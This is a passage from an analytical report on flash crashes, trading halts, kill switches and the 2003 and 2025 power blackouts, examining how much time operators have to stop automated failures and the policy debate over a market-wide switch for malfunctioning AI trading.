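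Many individual shares kept falling. Lower prices had triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell when a price drops to a chosen level. Many of these orders came from small investors, and there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below the securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall, and most other securities had returned to normal prices.

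Researchers kept arguing about the causes long afterwards. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell at very high speed, contributed to the crash by trading before slower participants could, but did not cause it. The later version reports that the link between these traders' holdings and price changes stayed the same while prices collapsed, but changed for the slower market makers. If the fast programs kept to their usual pattern, their owners may have seen no sign of a fault in their behaviour.

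The role of the fund company's program was also disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers. In a 2016 study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite against this claim, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is on offer. The market fell and recovered in 36 minutes, but researchers still disagreed six years later about what the program had done.

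### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

Even the market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, can be disrupted within minutes, though it is the largest and most liquid of its kind. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the 10-year bond, which falls when the bond's price rises, dropped by 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) and then rebounded. The drop took six minutes, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, a presentation by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues. The yield's range over the whole day was 37 basis points. Only three intraday moves since 1998 had been larger, and a major policy announcement drove each of them.

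This time the only notable news was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales an hour earlier. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), by staff from the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, found no single cause, but it did find that the quantity of bonds on offer at any moment had fallen sharply in the hour before. Bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a while offered few or no bonds for sale on the main platforms. Principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, stayed in the market but offered smaller amounts.

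Trading never stopped, however, and volumes reached record highs, so anyone who judged the market by whether it was open and busy would have thought it healthy. The staff also asked more generally whether high-speed electronic trading improves conditions on an average day but causes rare, severe disruptions.

Sterling fell faster still. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (Bank for International Settlements, 2017) gives a second-by-second account. At 00:07:03 London time, one pound bought $1.26. Eight seconds later it bought about $1.25, after traders had exchanged roughly £252 million on one platform, with most of the volume coming from sellers who accepted whatever price buyers offered. At 00:07:41, 38 seconds after the fall began, pounds sold for $1.1491, almost 9 percent below the starting price. A news story about Brexit that might look like the trigger appeared ten seconds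 after the fall began.

By 00:20 the pound had settled about 2.2 percent below its starting level, though the gap between buying and selling prices stayed wider than usual all night. The BIS pointed to several causes that probably worked together, including stop-loss orders and banks selling pounds to hedge options contracts. It also noted that staff on duty outside London hours had less experience trading sterling, lower risk limits, and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. Nobody could use much expertise in 38 seconds, so the staff's judgement would have mattered earlier, when they chose which programs to run and what limits to set on them.

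Data later collected by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, showed that investment banks and other dealers made sterling's fall worse by leaving the market. More than a year afterwards, the FCA acknowledged in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* that there was still no precise answer to how the crash had started. A program that stops quoting when prices jump is a sensible safeguard for a single dealer, but when many dealers' programs do this at once, the market loses the buyers it needs.

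| Failure | Time to the worst point | Size | Time to rebound | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US futures and shares, 6 May 2010 | 13 minutes in futures | Over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m. | About 23 minutes for futures to return nearly to their earlier level | Futures steadied after a five-second automatic pause, and shares recovered later |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and a loss of over $460 million | None for the firm | Knight stopped sending orders |
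| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | 6 minutes | 16 basis points on the 10-year yield | About 6 minutes | The yield rebounded with no halt in trading |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | 38 seconds | Almost 9 percent against the dollar | About 12 minutes to settle 2.2 percent down | Buyers returned gradually, while the futures exchange halted trading several times |

The 2010 recovery followed a pause, but Treasuries recovered without one, so the order of events alone doesn't show that the pause caused the 2010 recovery.

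### A market that recovers and a firm that does not

All three markets rebounded before anyone had worked out what had gone wrong. A price can recover without the kind of repair that a reactor or an ordering system needs. If a share that most investors value at $40 suddenly trades at $20, anyone with money to spare can expect to profit from buying it, even without knowing why it fell, and their buying pushes the price back up.

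This kind of recovery relies on people and firms outside the failure who have money available and are willing to step in. They provide slack in the system, so even a tightly coupled chain of automated orders can end quickly if enough of them are watching. But they might not always be there, and they would not restore a price that had fallen for good reason. The BIS observed that flash events up to 2016 had generally been short and had not immediately threatened financial stability, but it warned that they could damage confidence in markets.

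Knight could not rely on buyers of this kind to undo its loss. Its trades were binding, so after SMARS stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of shares it didn't want and owed billions of dollars of others. Knight probably lost more when prices returned to normal, because it had pushed some prices up by buying and others down by selling. Its loss was about 7 percent of the unwanted positions, in line with the moves of 5 or 10 percent that the SEC found in many of the stocks. Other traders got better prices at Knight's expense.

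The loss left Knight seriously short of the capital that regulators require brokers to hold. Eleven months later, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG Holdings. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with the trading loss.

The recoveries did not help some participants, whose position was more like Knight's. An investor whose stop-loss order sold a share for a fraction of its value at 2:50 p.m. on 6 May 2010 gained nothing when the price returned at 3:08. Exchanges cancelled some of that day's trades, and in 2016 some currency traders cancelled deals or agreed on new prices. Such remedies depend on rules or on the other party's consent, and the currency market had no agreed method even for deciding how low the pound had fallen.

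A firm's recovery window therefore depends on how much it can afford to lose. Capital gives a trading firm time to recover, as a stock of insulin does for a hospital. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm that could survive losing $100 million would have had about 10 minutes to stop the orders, and one that could survive losing $1 billion would have had a little over an hour and a half. The same calculation applies whether the orders come from a forgotten function or a trained model, as long as the model has the same access to the market and no automatic trading limit.

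## Do trading halts and kill switches restore time to respond?

An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's orders within about a second, while Knight's staff took 45 minutes. Regulators have tried to add such stops at several points between a trading program and the market. Pre-trade limits block a firm's orders before they reach an exchange. A kill switch lets a firm or an exchange cancel orders waiting there. Circuit breakers pause trading in one share or in the whole market. Their main appeal in a fast market is that they can all work before anyone has found the fault.

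### Blocking orders before they reach an exchange

In the United States the main safeguard is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). At the time, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to exchanges under the broker's identity, and trading programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that repeats an order for 300 shares at $20. At 1,000 orders a second, it would place $6 million of orders every second, or $720 million if staff took two minutes to notice.

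Under the rule, the broker's software must check each order before sending it. The software rejects orders that would take the broker or its customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is far out of line or they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control these limits itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. People therefore make the important decision in advance, when they choose the limits, and the software applies them almost instantly.

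The hard part is choosing what a limit should count. Brokers had to comply with the market access rule from July 2011, a year before Knight's failure, but Knight had never connected its limit to its orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists less dramatic mistakes at other firms. Some set limits too loosely for their type of business, some had no proper procedure for restoring a limit after a temporary change, and some relied on several separate controls without considering them together. With separate controls, a program that spreads its orders over several connections could stay within the limit on each one while the total became dangerous.

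Some brokers and exchanges had wanted the exchanges to run the checks, so that every order would face the same test. The SEC welcomed exchanges' checks as an addition but kept the brokers responsible.

### Kill functions in Europe

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires similar pre-trade limits from firms that use trading algorithms, and Britain has kept the text in its own law. It also requires a throttle, which counts how often a strategy has run and, after a preset number, disables the trading system until a designated staff member turns it back on. Power Peg, the old function that caused Knight's losses, had lost almost exactly this kind of counter.

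When something gets past the limits, the firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds. The firm must then be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel some and leave the rest.

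ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine several switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders immediately. ESMA also suggested "adequate and gradual procedures" to avoid disrupting the market. Firms therefore have to be able to withdraw orders either immediately or gradually, and someone has to choose between the two under pressure.

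Cancelling orders also cannot undo completed trades, such as those that left Knight with unwanted shares. It doesn't stop a program from sending new orders either, so the regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions it leaves behind. The shutdown must not cause disorderly trading.

If a firm cannot cancel its own orders, the exchange can cancel them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the European Commission's regulation on trading venues, requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request if its own systems have failed, when the market contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The exchange can suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of others, including the regulator.

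On paper, then, it is fairly clear who can stop a single faulty firm, but responsibility may be less clear inside firms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. The weaknesses it found included unclear ownership of trade controls and uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff, according to *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. When a firm has only a few minutes to act, working out who owns a control could take too long.

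### A kill switch in use

Trading firms are secretive, so it is harder to find out how long people take to use a kill switch. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on 189 interviews at 141 institutions and visits to Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. Tyler uses a machine-learning system to devise its trading strategies, so the case is rare evidence about people stopping a learned system, although the learned part did not fail.

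In February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the undersea cables that Tyler relied on to monitor its US trading. The network provider had placed the cables far apart so that one could back up the other. Tyler's trading system, in the exchange's data centre in Illinois, carried on trading, but staff in London lost their fast view of its orders and received an automatic alert. The head of trading worked with engineers, the network provider and the exchange, switched to a slower monitoring tool, decided that it was not good enough, and activated the kill switch, by which time almost 30 minutes had passed.

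At Knight's average rate, 30 minutes of faulty trading would have cost about $300 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since Tyler's system was still trading normally, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Tyler pressed the kill switch because it could no longer monitor its trading closely, while most firms press it when their losses become excessive. But Tyler had gone further in its safety practices than any other firm the researchers encountered, and its staff still needed half an hour to determine that they should stop.

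Practice might help people respond faster. In 2018 Tyler hired a US law firm to run a simulated disaster in which its strategies combined to cause a market panic while the monitoring was defective. Engineers had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers called the protections extremely strong, and Tyler tightened some monitoring procedures afterwards. But the exercise could test only a failure that its designers had imagined. Tyler had also let the researchers, Min and Borch, name it, so it had reasons to want to look careful. They acknowledge this problem and checked what staff told them against internal documents and their own observations.

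### Price bands and market-wide halts

Circuit breakers take the decision away from individual firms. After the 2010 crash, US regulators introduced price bands for single shares. For most large companies, the band runs from 5 percent below to 5 percent above the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody may trade the share below $38 or above $42. Smaller companies have wider bands. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes, and every other venue must do the same.

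A market-wide halt stops all US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, unless the fall comes after 3:25 p.m. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day.

| Mechanism | Signal | Who or what acts | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order would break a limit or looks like a mistake | The broker's software | That order |
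| Throttle (EU) | A strategy has repeated too many times | The firm's software | The trading system, until staff restart it |
| Kill function (EU) | Someone's judgement that orders must go | The firm or the exchange | Orders that have not yet executed |
| Price band (US) | A share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | The exchange that lists the share | Trading in that share for at least five minutes |
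| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent | All share exchanges together | All share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

### What happened when trading stopped

The best-known successful trading halt lasted five seconds. On 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in S&P 500 futures because stop-loss orders were about to push the price beyond a preset range. Five seconds is a long time for programs that react in microseconds, but too short for a person to diagnose anything. If the pause helped, it did so by giving buyers time to place new orders.

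Min and Borch report that earlier halts on the New York Stock Exchange did nothing to calm the market that day. One likely reason is that US shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, by their count, so orders can go elsewhere when one exchange stops. The futures contract traded on a single exchange, so a pause there stopped all trading in it. The later price bands fix this problem for shares because they apply to every venue.

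Trading halts caused a different problem on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets. The S&P 500 never fell the 7 percent needed for a market-wide halt, but there were 1,278 separate halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that investors can trade as if it were one share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. The halts left traders unsure what a basket was worth or whether they could trade its contents, so many traders held back, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each halt followed a sensible rule for one security, but together the halts disrupted the trading that kept prices in line.

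In March 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the 7 percent threshold halted the whole US share market on four days (the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th). On the first three, the halt came within about six minutes of the opening. The market reopened each time and never reached the 13 percent threshold, but it closed 9.5 percent down on the 12th and 12 percent down on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. That is plausible, but nobody can observe the same days without halts, and the exchanges were judging their own mechanism. The halts also could not change the fact that investors had good reason to think shares were worth less.

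China's experience was much worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended it for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, the second within about seven minutes of reopening. It reached both again on 7 January, the second about two minutes after reopening, and investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour that day. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

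### The magnet effect

Many observers blamed the Chinese failure on the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it happens and so trigger it. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that this can happen without any panic. In their model, some investors are keener on shares than others and borrow to hold more of them. While the market is open, a borrower whose shares lose value can stay solvent by selling a few at a time. A halt removes that option, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes, so borrowers have to reduce their debts before the halt. They must sell to the less keen investors, who will buy only at a lower price. Because everyone can foresee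 this, the price becomes lower and more volatile as it nears the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. An earlier version of the paper found that the volatility effect was stronger when the less keen investors owned only a small part of the market's wealth.

The evidence is mixed on whether price limits pull prices toward them. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which capped how far a share's price could move in a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence was weak for the lower limit, which matters most in a crash. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction, so traders knew they would soon be able to trade again. Perhaps a halt attracts sellers mainly when they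 fear being locked in for long.

China's experience fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because investors were also worried about the economy and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The US thresholds are further apart than China's were, and in March 2020 the market did not fall quickly from the first to the second.

Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) examined US trading pauses in single shares. The pauses tended to interrupt a price trend and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. The pauses therefore gave traders useful time, but did not calm the market as the usual justification for them suggests they should.

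### When caution drains the market

Tyler's kill switch protected Tyler, and the firm's exit from the market probably made little difference to anyone else. But if many firms leave at once to protect themselves, they can do damage, as dealers did when they left the sterling market in 2016. The FCA's review describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, which other traders need in order to buy and sell, and as a link between separate markets.

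Min and Borch illustrate the danger with a technical fault on 6 May 2010. Trading firms received prices directly from each exchange and also from a slower public feed, and many compared the two to check for errors. That day the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late, but for several shares its public data fell more than 20 seconds behind on average. The firms' software treated the mismatch as a possible sign of bad data. Many programs stopped trading automatically, as their designers had intended, and the market lost buyers when they were most needed. Loss limits at other firms had a similar effect.

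How much the data checks contributed is uncertain. SEC and CFTC staff did not think they played a dominant role, but later researchers disputed this. Min and Borch nevertheless conclude that excellent safety practices at every firm could sometimes make the whole market less stable.

A market-wide halt stops buyers and sellers at the same moment, whereas a kill switch removes only the firm that uses it, and other traders were often relying on that firm to buy.

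Min and Borch suggest stronger duties for market makers, firms that agree to keep offering to buy and sell in return for benefits from the exchange. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement for derivatives required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A similar agreement at CME Amsterdam excused them in exceptional circumstances such as extreme volatility, which is when others need them. But a market maker that has lost track of its own orders, as Tyler had, should not have to keep trading. The exemption would have to cover firms that can't trade safely but not those that would simply prefer not to trade, and a regulator could rarely tell which was which until afterwards.

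### A market-wide switch for faulty AI?

In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum in Portugal that the financial system would probably come to operate more autonomously (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought this could change quickly. She said that AI agents could amplify a market fall if they responded alike to the same trigger, and that having a person approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic".

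Breeden raised several questions for research, including whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could restrict or halt trading everywhere if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. Seers (2026) reported this as a measure under consideration, which is slightly stronger than Breeden's wording. The Bank had already told Parliament in April that it was testing AI risks through simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), and Breeden presented the switches as something such work could explore. She did not say who would operate them or what would trigger them.

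European regulators have so far built on the existing controls. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors of algorithmic trading that focuses on matters such as pre-trade limits and testing and also touches on AI. ESMA has separately proposed requiring trading venues to set up circuit breakers, according to *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

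Exchanges are the obvious candidates to operate a new switch because they already halt trading and can suspend a member, but each controls only its own venue. A market-wide switch might have to cover shares, futures, bonds and currencies in several countries. Regulators could coordinate this, though probably not within the 38 seconds that sterling took to fall almost 9 percent in 2016. An effective switch would therefore have to be automatic, or else serve to prevent a second fall.

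Choosing what should trigger the switch is a harder problem. Existing circuit breakers respond to prices, so they work whether the cause is a faulty model, a forgotten function or a pandemic. If the new switch also responded to prices, it would add little except wider coverage. If it responded only to faulty AI, someone would first have to establish that AI was at fault, and that would again take time. Firms in the EU must be able to say which algorithm sent an order, but that doesn't reveal whether the algorithm is faulty. In the case that worries Breeden, every model might be working as its designers intended, and only their combined behaviour would be harmful.

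A switch could instead watch for signs of such behaviour, such as many firms selling the same thing at once. Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Min and Borch cite research suggesting that about 14 small flash crashes occur on an average US trading day, most of them too brief to concern anyone. A sensitive switch would keep interrupting healthy markets, and the magnet effect might lead programs to sell as the market neared the threshold, while an insensitive switch would probably act after the price bands had.

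A pause is also safer in some markets than in others. A 15-minute halt in share trading is close to safe, because companies keep working and most investors can wait. But an investor who has to raise cash that day can't sell during the halt, and losses may keep growing in related markets that stay open. Halting government bond trading is riskier, because banks and funds use the bonds every day to borrow the cash they need to pay others. A long halt could turn a fall in prices into missed payments. Currencies trade largely between dealers around the world, and no single exchange could stop them all. When sterling fell in 2016, the futures exchange halted trading several times while dealers elsewhere continued.

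Payments have almost no safe state, because shops and employers cannot wait long for money. Discussing cyber attacks on banks' core systems, Breeden raised the possibility that one institution might take over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme. She also asked whether key firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild a compromised system quickly from scratch. These measures would let customers keep using the service during the repair, but a bank would have to prepare them long before it needed them.

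## What do blackouts show about systems that cannot be paused?

Exchanges can stop trading for 15 minutes with little harm, but power grid operators have to correct faults while the grid runs, because shutting it down would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent. Two blackouts that each cut off about 50 million people, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, give an idea of how long operators have to do this. AI caused neither blackout. In 2003 a bug in conventional software hid the trouble from operators, and in 2025 the voltage rose faster than people could bring it down.

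### Why a grid cannot wait

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives two basic reasons why grids are hard to run. Electricity travels at close to the speed of light and is expensive to store in large quantities, so generators must produce it at the moment customers use it. Operators also cannot steer it with valves, as they could with water or gas. It flows along every available path, with more on the paths that have less resistance. Batteries store more electricity now than in 2004, but operators still have to match supply to demand from one second to the next.

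Grid operators use frequency and voltage to judge whether the system is stable. Frequency, normally 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Large deviations can make generators vibrate and damage their turbines. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. A region's voltage sags and may collapse if it has too little reactive power, and climbs until electricity arcs across the insulation if it has too much. Some generators and special devices can supply or absorb reactive power.

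A protective relay measures conditions on a line, transformer or generator and, if they become dangerous, opens a circuit breaker to disconnect it. This protects equipment that might take months to replace, but the power that a disconnected line was carrying shifts instantly to other lines.

Suppose three identical lines each carry 600 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 MW. A tree touches one line, and that line's relay disconnects it. The other two now carry 900 MW each, which is within their limit. If a second line fails before anyone reduces the flow, all 1,800 MW moves to the last line, and its relay disconnects it too. The city goes dark although every relay worked correctly.

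Grid operators plan for the first of these failures. Under the N-1 criterion, the system must be able to survive the loss of any one major component. After each loss, operators have to adjust the system so that it could survive another, and to do that they need to know that something has failed.

Grid operators' last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off some customers to save the rest. In the example, cutting 800 MW of demand after the first failure would have reduced the city's demand to 1,000 MW, which a single line could carry. Load shedding is the closest a grid comes to a pause. Relays can do it automatically when the frequency falls very low, and operators can order it earlier.

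### The Northeast blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario, but it began with one Ohio utility, FirstEnergy. At 2:14 p.m. the software that alerted FirstEnergy's control room operators to failed lines and abnormal readings stopped working. Nothing warned them that it had failed, and the absence of alarms looked the same as normal operation. The Register (2004) reported that the bug was in a program compiled from four million lines of code.

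Power lines sag when they carry a heavy current, and FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees beneath some of its lines. At 3:05 p.m. it lost a 345,000-volt line, one of the main lines in its network. It lost two more in roughly the next 40 minutes, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Smaller lines in northern Ohio began to fail at 3:39 p.m.

People outside FirstEnergy saw parts of this. *Overseers Missed Big Picture as Failures Led to Blackout* (Lipton, Perez-Pena and Wald, 2003) describes a telephone call 22 minutes before the blackout between officials at two organisations that oversaw the region's grid. One of them had noticed the loss of a major Ohio line. They thought the problems were troubling but still routine.

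NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of North America's grids, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), its technical report, that FirstEnergy's operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect that their alarms had failed. NERC held the operators partly responsible because the complete absence of new alarms should have made them suspicious. It added that, had they known, they could have warned neighbouring operators to watch Ohio more closely, although no procedure specifically required them to.

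| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops |
| 3:05 | The first 345,000-volt line fails |
| 3:39 | Smaller lines in northern Ohio begin to fail |
| After 3:44 | FirstEnergy's operators begin to suspect the alarm failure |
| 4:05:57 | Another 345,000-volt line, Sammis–Star, disconnects |
| 4:08:59 to 4:09:07 | More high-voltage lines in Ohio disconnect |
| 4:10:36 to 4:10:46 | Lines and power plants disconnect in Michigan, and the Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
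| By 4:12 | The Northeast has broken up into separate electrical islands |

People had almost 1 hour and 52 minutes to act between the alarm failure and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, but FirstEnergy's operators spent more than 90 of those minutes unaware that their alarms had failed. After Sammis–Star disconnected, the cascade took about six minutes. The worst of it took about ten seconds, which was too fast for even better operators to do anything useful.

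Cutting a small share of demand earlier would probably have contained the blackout. An investigator named Silverstein told reporters that if FirstEnergy had disconnected 1,500 MW of demand in northern Ohio, the blackout "would have been a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 MW customers eventually lost. His claim can't be tested, but it is plausible because load shedding is a standard response to an unstable grid and the lines failed one at a time over more than an hour.

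The operators would still have faced an unpleasant choice. Load shedding certainly harms the customers who lose power, but operators can't be sure that a blackout would otherwise happen. If it works, many people will think it was unnecessary. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, which suggests that it thought fear of blame could slow them down. Its 46 recommendations also included better real-time tools for operators. The one it considered most important was a law making reliability standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

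Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Canada had a net loss of 18.9 million work hours, and its economy shrank by 0.7 percent that August.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Operators in the Iberian blackout had plenty of readings but much less time. A panel of 49 experts, most from Europe's grid operators and regulators, investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

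Spain began the day of the blackout with less capacity to control its voltage than it had planned. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, explains that a generating unit in Andalusia, in the south, had become unavailable the previous evening. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, checked the system's security and decided that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 a.m. but stayed within the permitted range.

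Just after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. One oscillation, from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly affected Spain and Portugal and came from electronic converters in one area of southern Spain. Another, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a familiar type in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other. The oscillations died down after Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, which was to reconnect lines, reduce Spain's exports to France, and fix the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries.

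The remedy also tended to raise the voltage, because it spread less power over more lines, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line tends to raise the voltage around it. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power and so lower the voltage, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 the oscillations were over and the voltage was within the normal European range, but the system had less protection against a rise.

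Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes what happened next. From 12:32:00 the voltage rose at many points. Large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, regardless of the voltage. A plant that halved its output therefore halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. Smaller wind and solar units dropped another 208 MW, and rooftop solar panels switched off to protect themselves, so homes and businesses drew more power from the grid.

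At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the Spanish grid lost 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within two more seconds another 928 MW across several provinces. Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others and set off more relays. Spain lost more than 2,500 MW in the 78 seconds after the voltage began to rise. Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and the last ordinary lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21. The direct-current link followed at 12:33:24, 84 seconds after the voltage began to rise.

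Some of these relays acted too early. The panel found that some plants had set their protection to disconnect below the voltage the rules required them to withstand, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. By Gouverneur's figures, the high-voltage side of the transformer at Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when it tripped, inside the European limit of 420. Spain had also left little margin, because it allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods and required some generators to stay connected only up to that level.

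At 12:32, Spain was using only about 58 percent of the capacity of its shunt reactors, which lower voltage. Staff switched the reactors by hand, which took longer than the time available. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but the operators could hardly have created these reserves in the 57 seconds before the first big disconnection.

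The automatic defences did not help either, although they worked as designed. They cut off customers when the frequency fell, because their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. But cutting demand doesn't lower excessive voltage, since it leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise voltage. Some load-shedding schemes also disconnect the solar panels in the neighbourhoods they cut off, which removes generation that the grid needs.

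| | Northeast, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What operators could see | Their alarms had failed without their knowledge | Normal voltage a minute before the first big disconnection |
| Time to act once trouble had begun | Almost 1 hour 52 minutes after the alarms failed | 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise |
| Length of the cascade | About 6 minutes | Under 30 seconds |
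| What could probably have prevented it | Cutting about 1,500 MW of demand in Ohio | Larger reserves for absorbing reactive power, ready beforehand |

In 2003, operators who understood the situation could have saved the grid. In 2025, people made the decisions that mattered hours, months or years before the blackout, when they chose which plants to run, how to set relays, and whether to automate the shunt reactors. Red Eléctrica's staff had some chance to improve matters in the ten minutes between the end of the oscillations and the final voltage rise, but little reason to think they needed to.

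### Disagreement about the cause

The panel blamed a combination of weak voltage control, oscillations, sudden cuts in output and plants that disconnected, none of which would have caused the blackout alone. In its press release, ENTSO-E (2026) says the blackout showed how local developments can have "system-wide implications". The panel's task was technical, so it did not assign liability, which others in Spain have argued over.

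Red Eléctrica (2025) held generators responsible, arguing that plants obliged to regulate voltage actively had absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It said its own reactors had worked correctly but were not suited to making up for the generators' failure. It also rejected the idea that the grid had too little inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines in conventional power stations. The panel's simulations support this last point, since more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

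The panel's findings on the generators are less clear-cut. Several large conventional generators met the required level less than 75 percent of the time, but the rules didn't specify how quickly a plant had to respond to a change in voltage and imposed no financial penalty for falling short. According to Gouverneur, Spain's regulator allowed generators to be outside the required range for a quarter of the time. A plant could therefore comply with the rules and still give little help during the critical minute.

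Red Eléctrica's defence also raises a question about its planning. It acknowledged that it had assumed every generator would meet its obligations when it decided which plants to run, which is why it could do without a replacement for the missing unit in Andalusia. An operator that can see generators falling short on ordinary days should arguably plan for it. The unused reactors were also part of Red Eléctrica's own network.

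Renewable energy associations offered a different defence. In a joint statement carried by the trade outlet Strategic Energy, they said that the law had not allowed renewable plants to take part in voltage control at the time. Spain changed the rule on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout also raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, while the government and some experts denied that these had put the grid at risk. The panel's findings don't fully support either side. Solar and wind plants did make the voltage less stable, but largely because the rules required them to operate in a way that had this effect.

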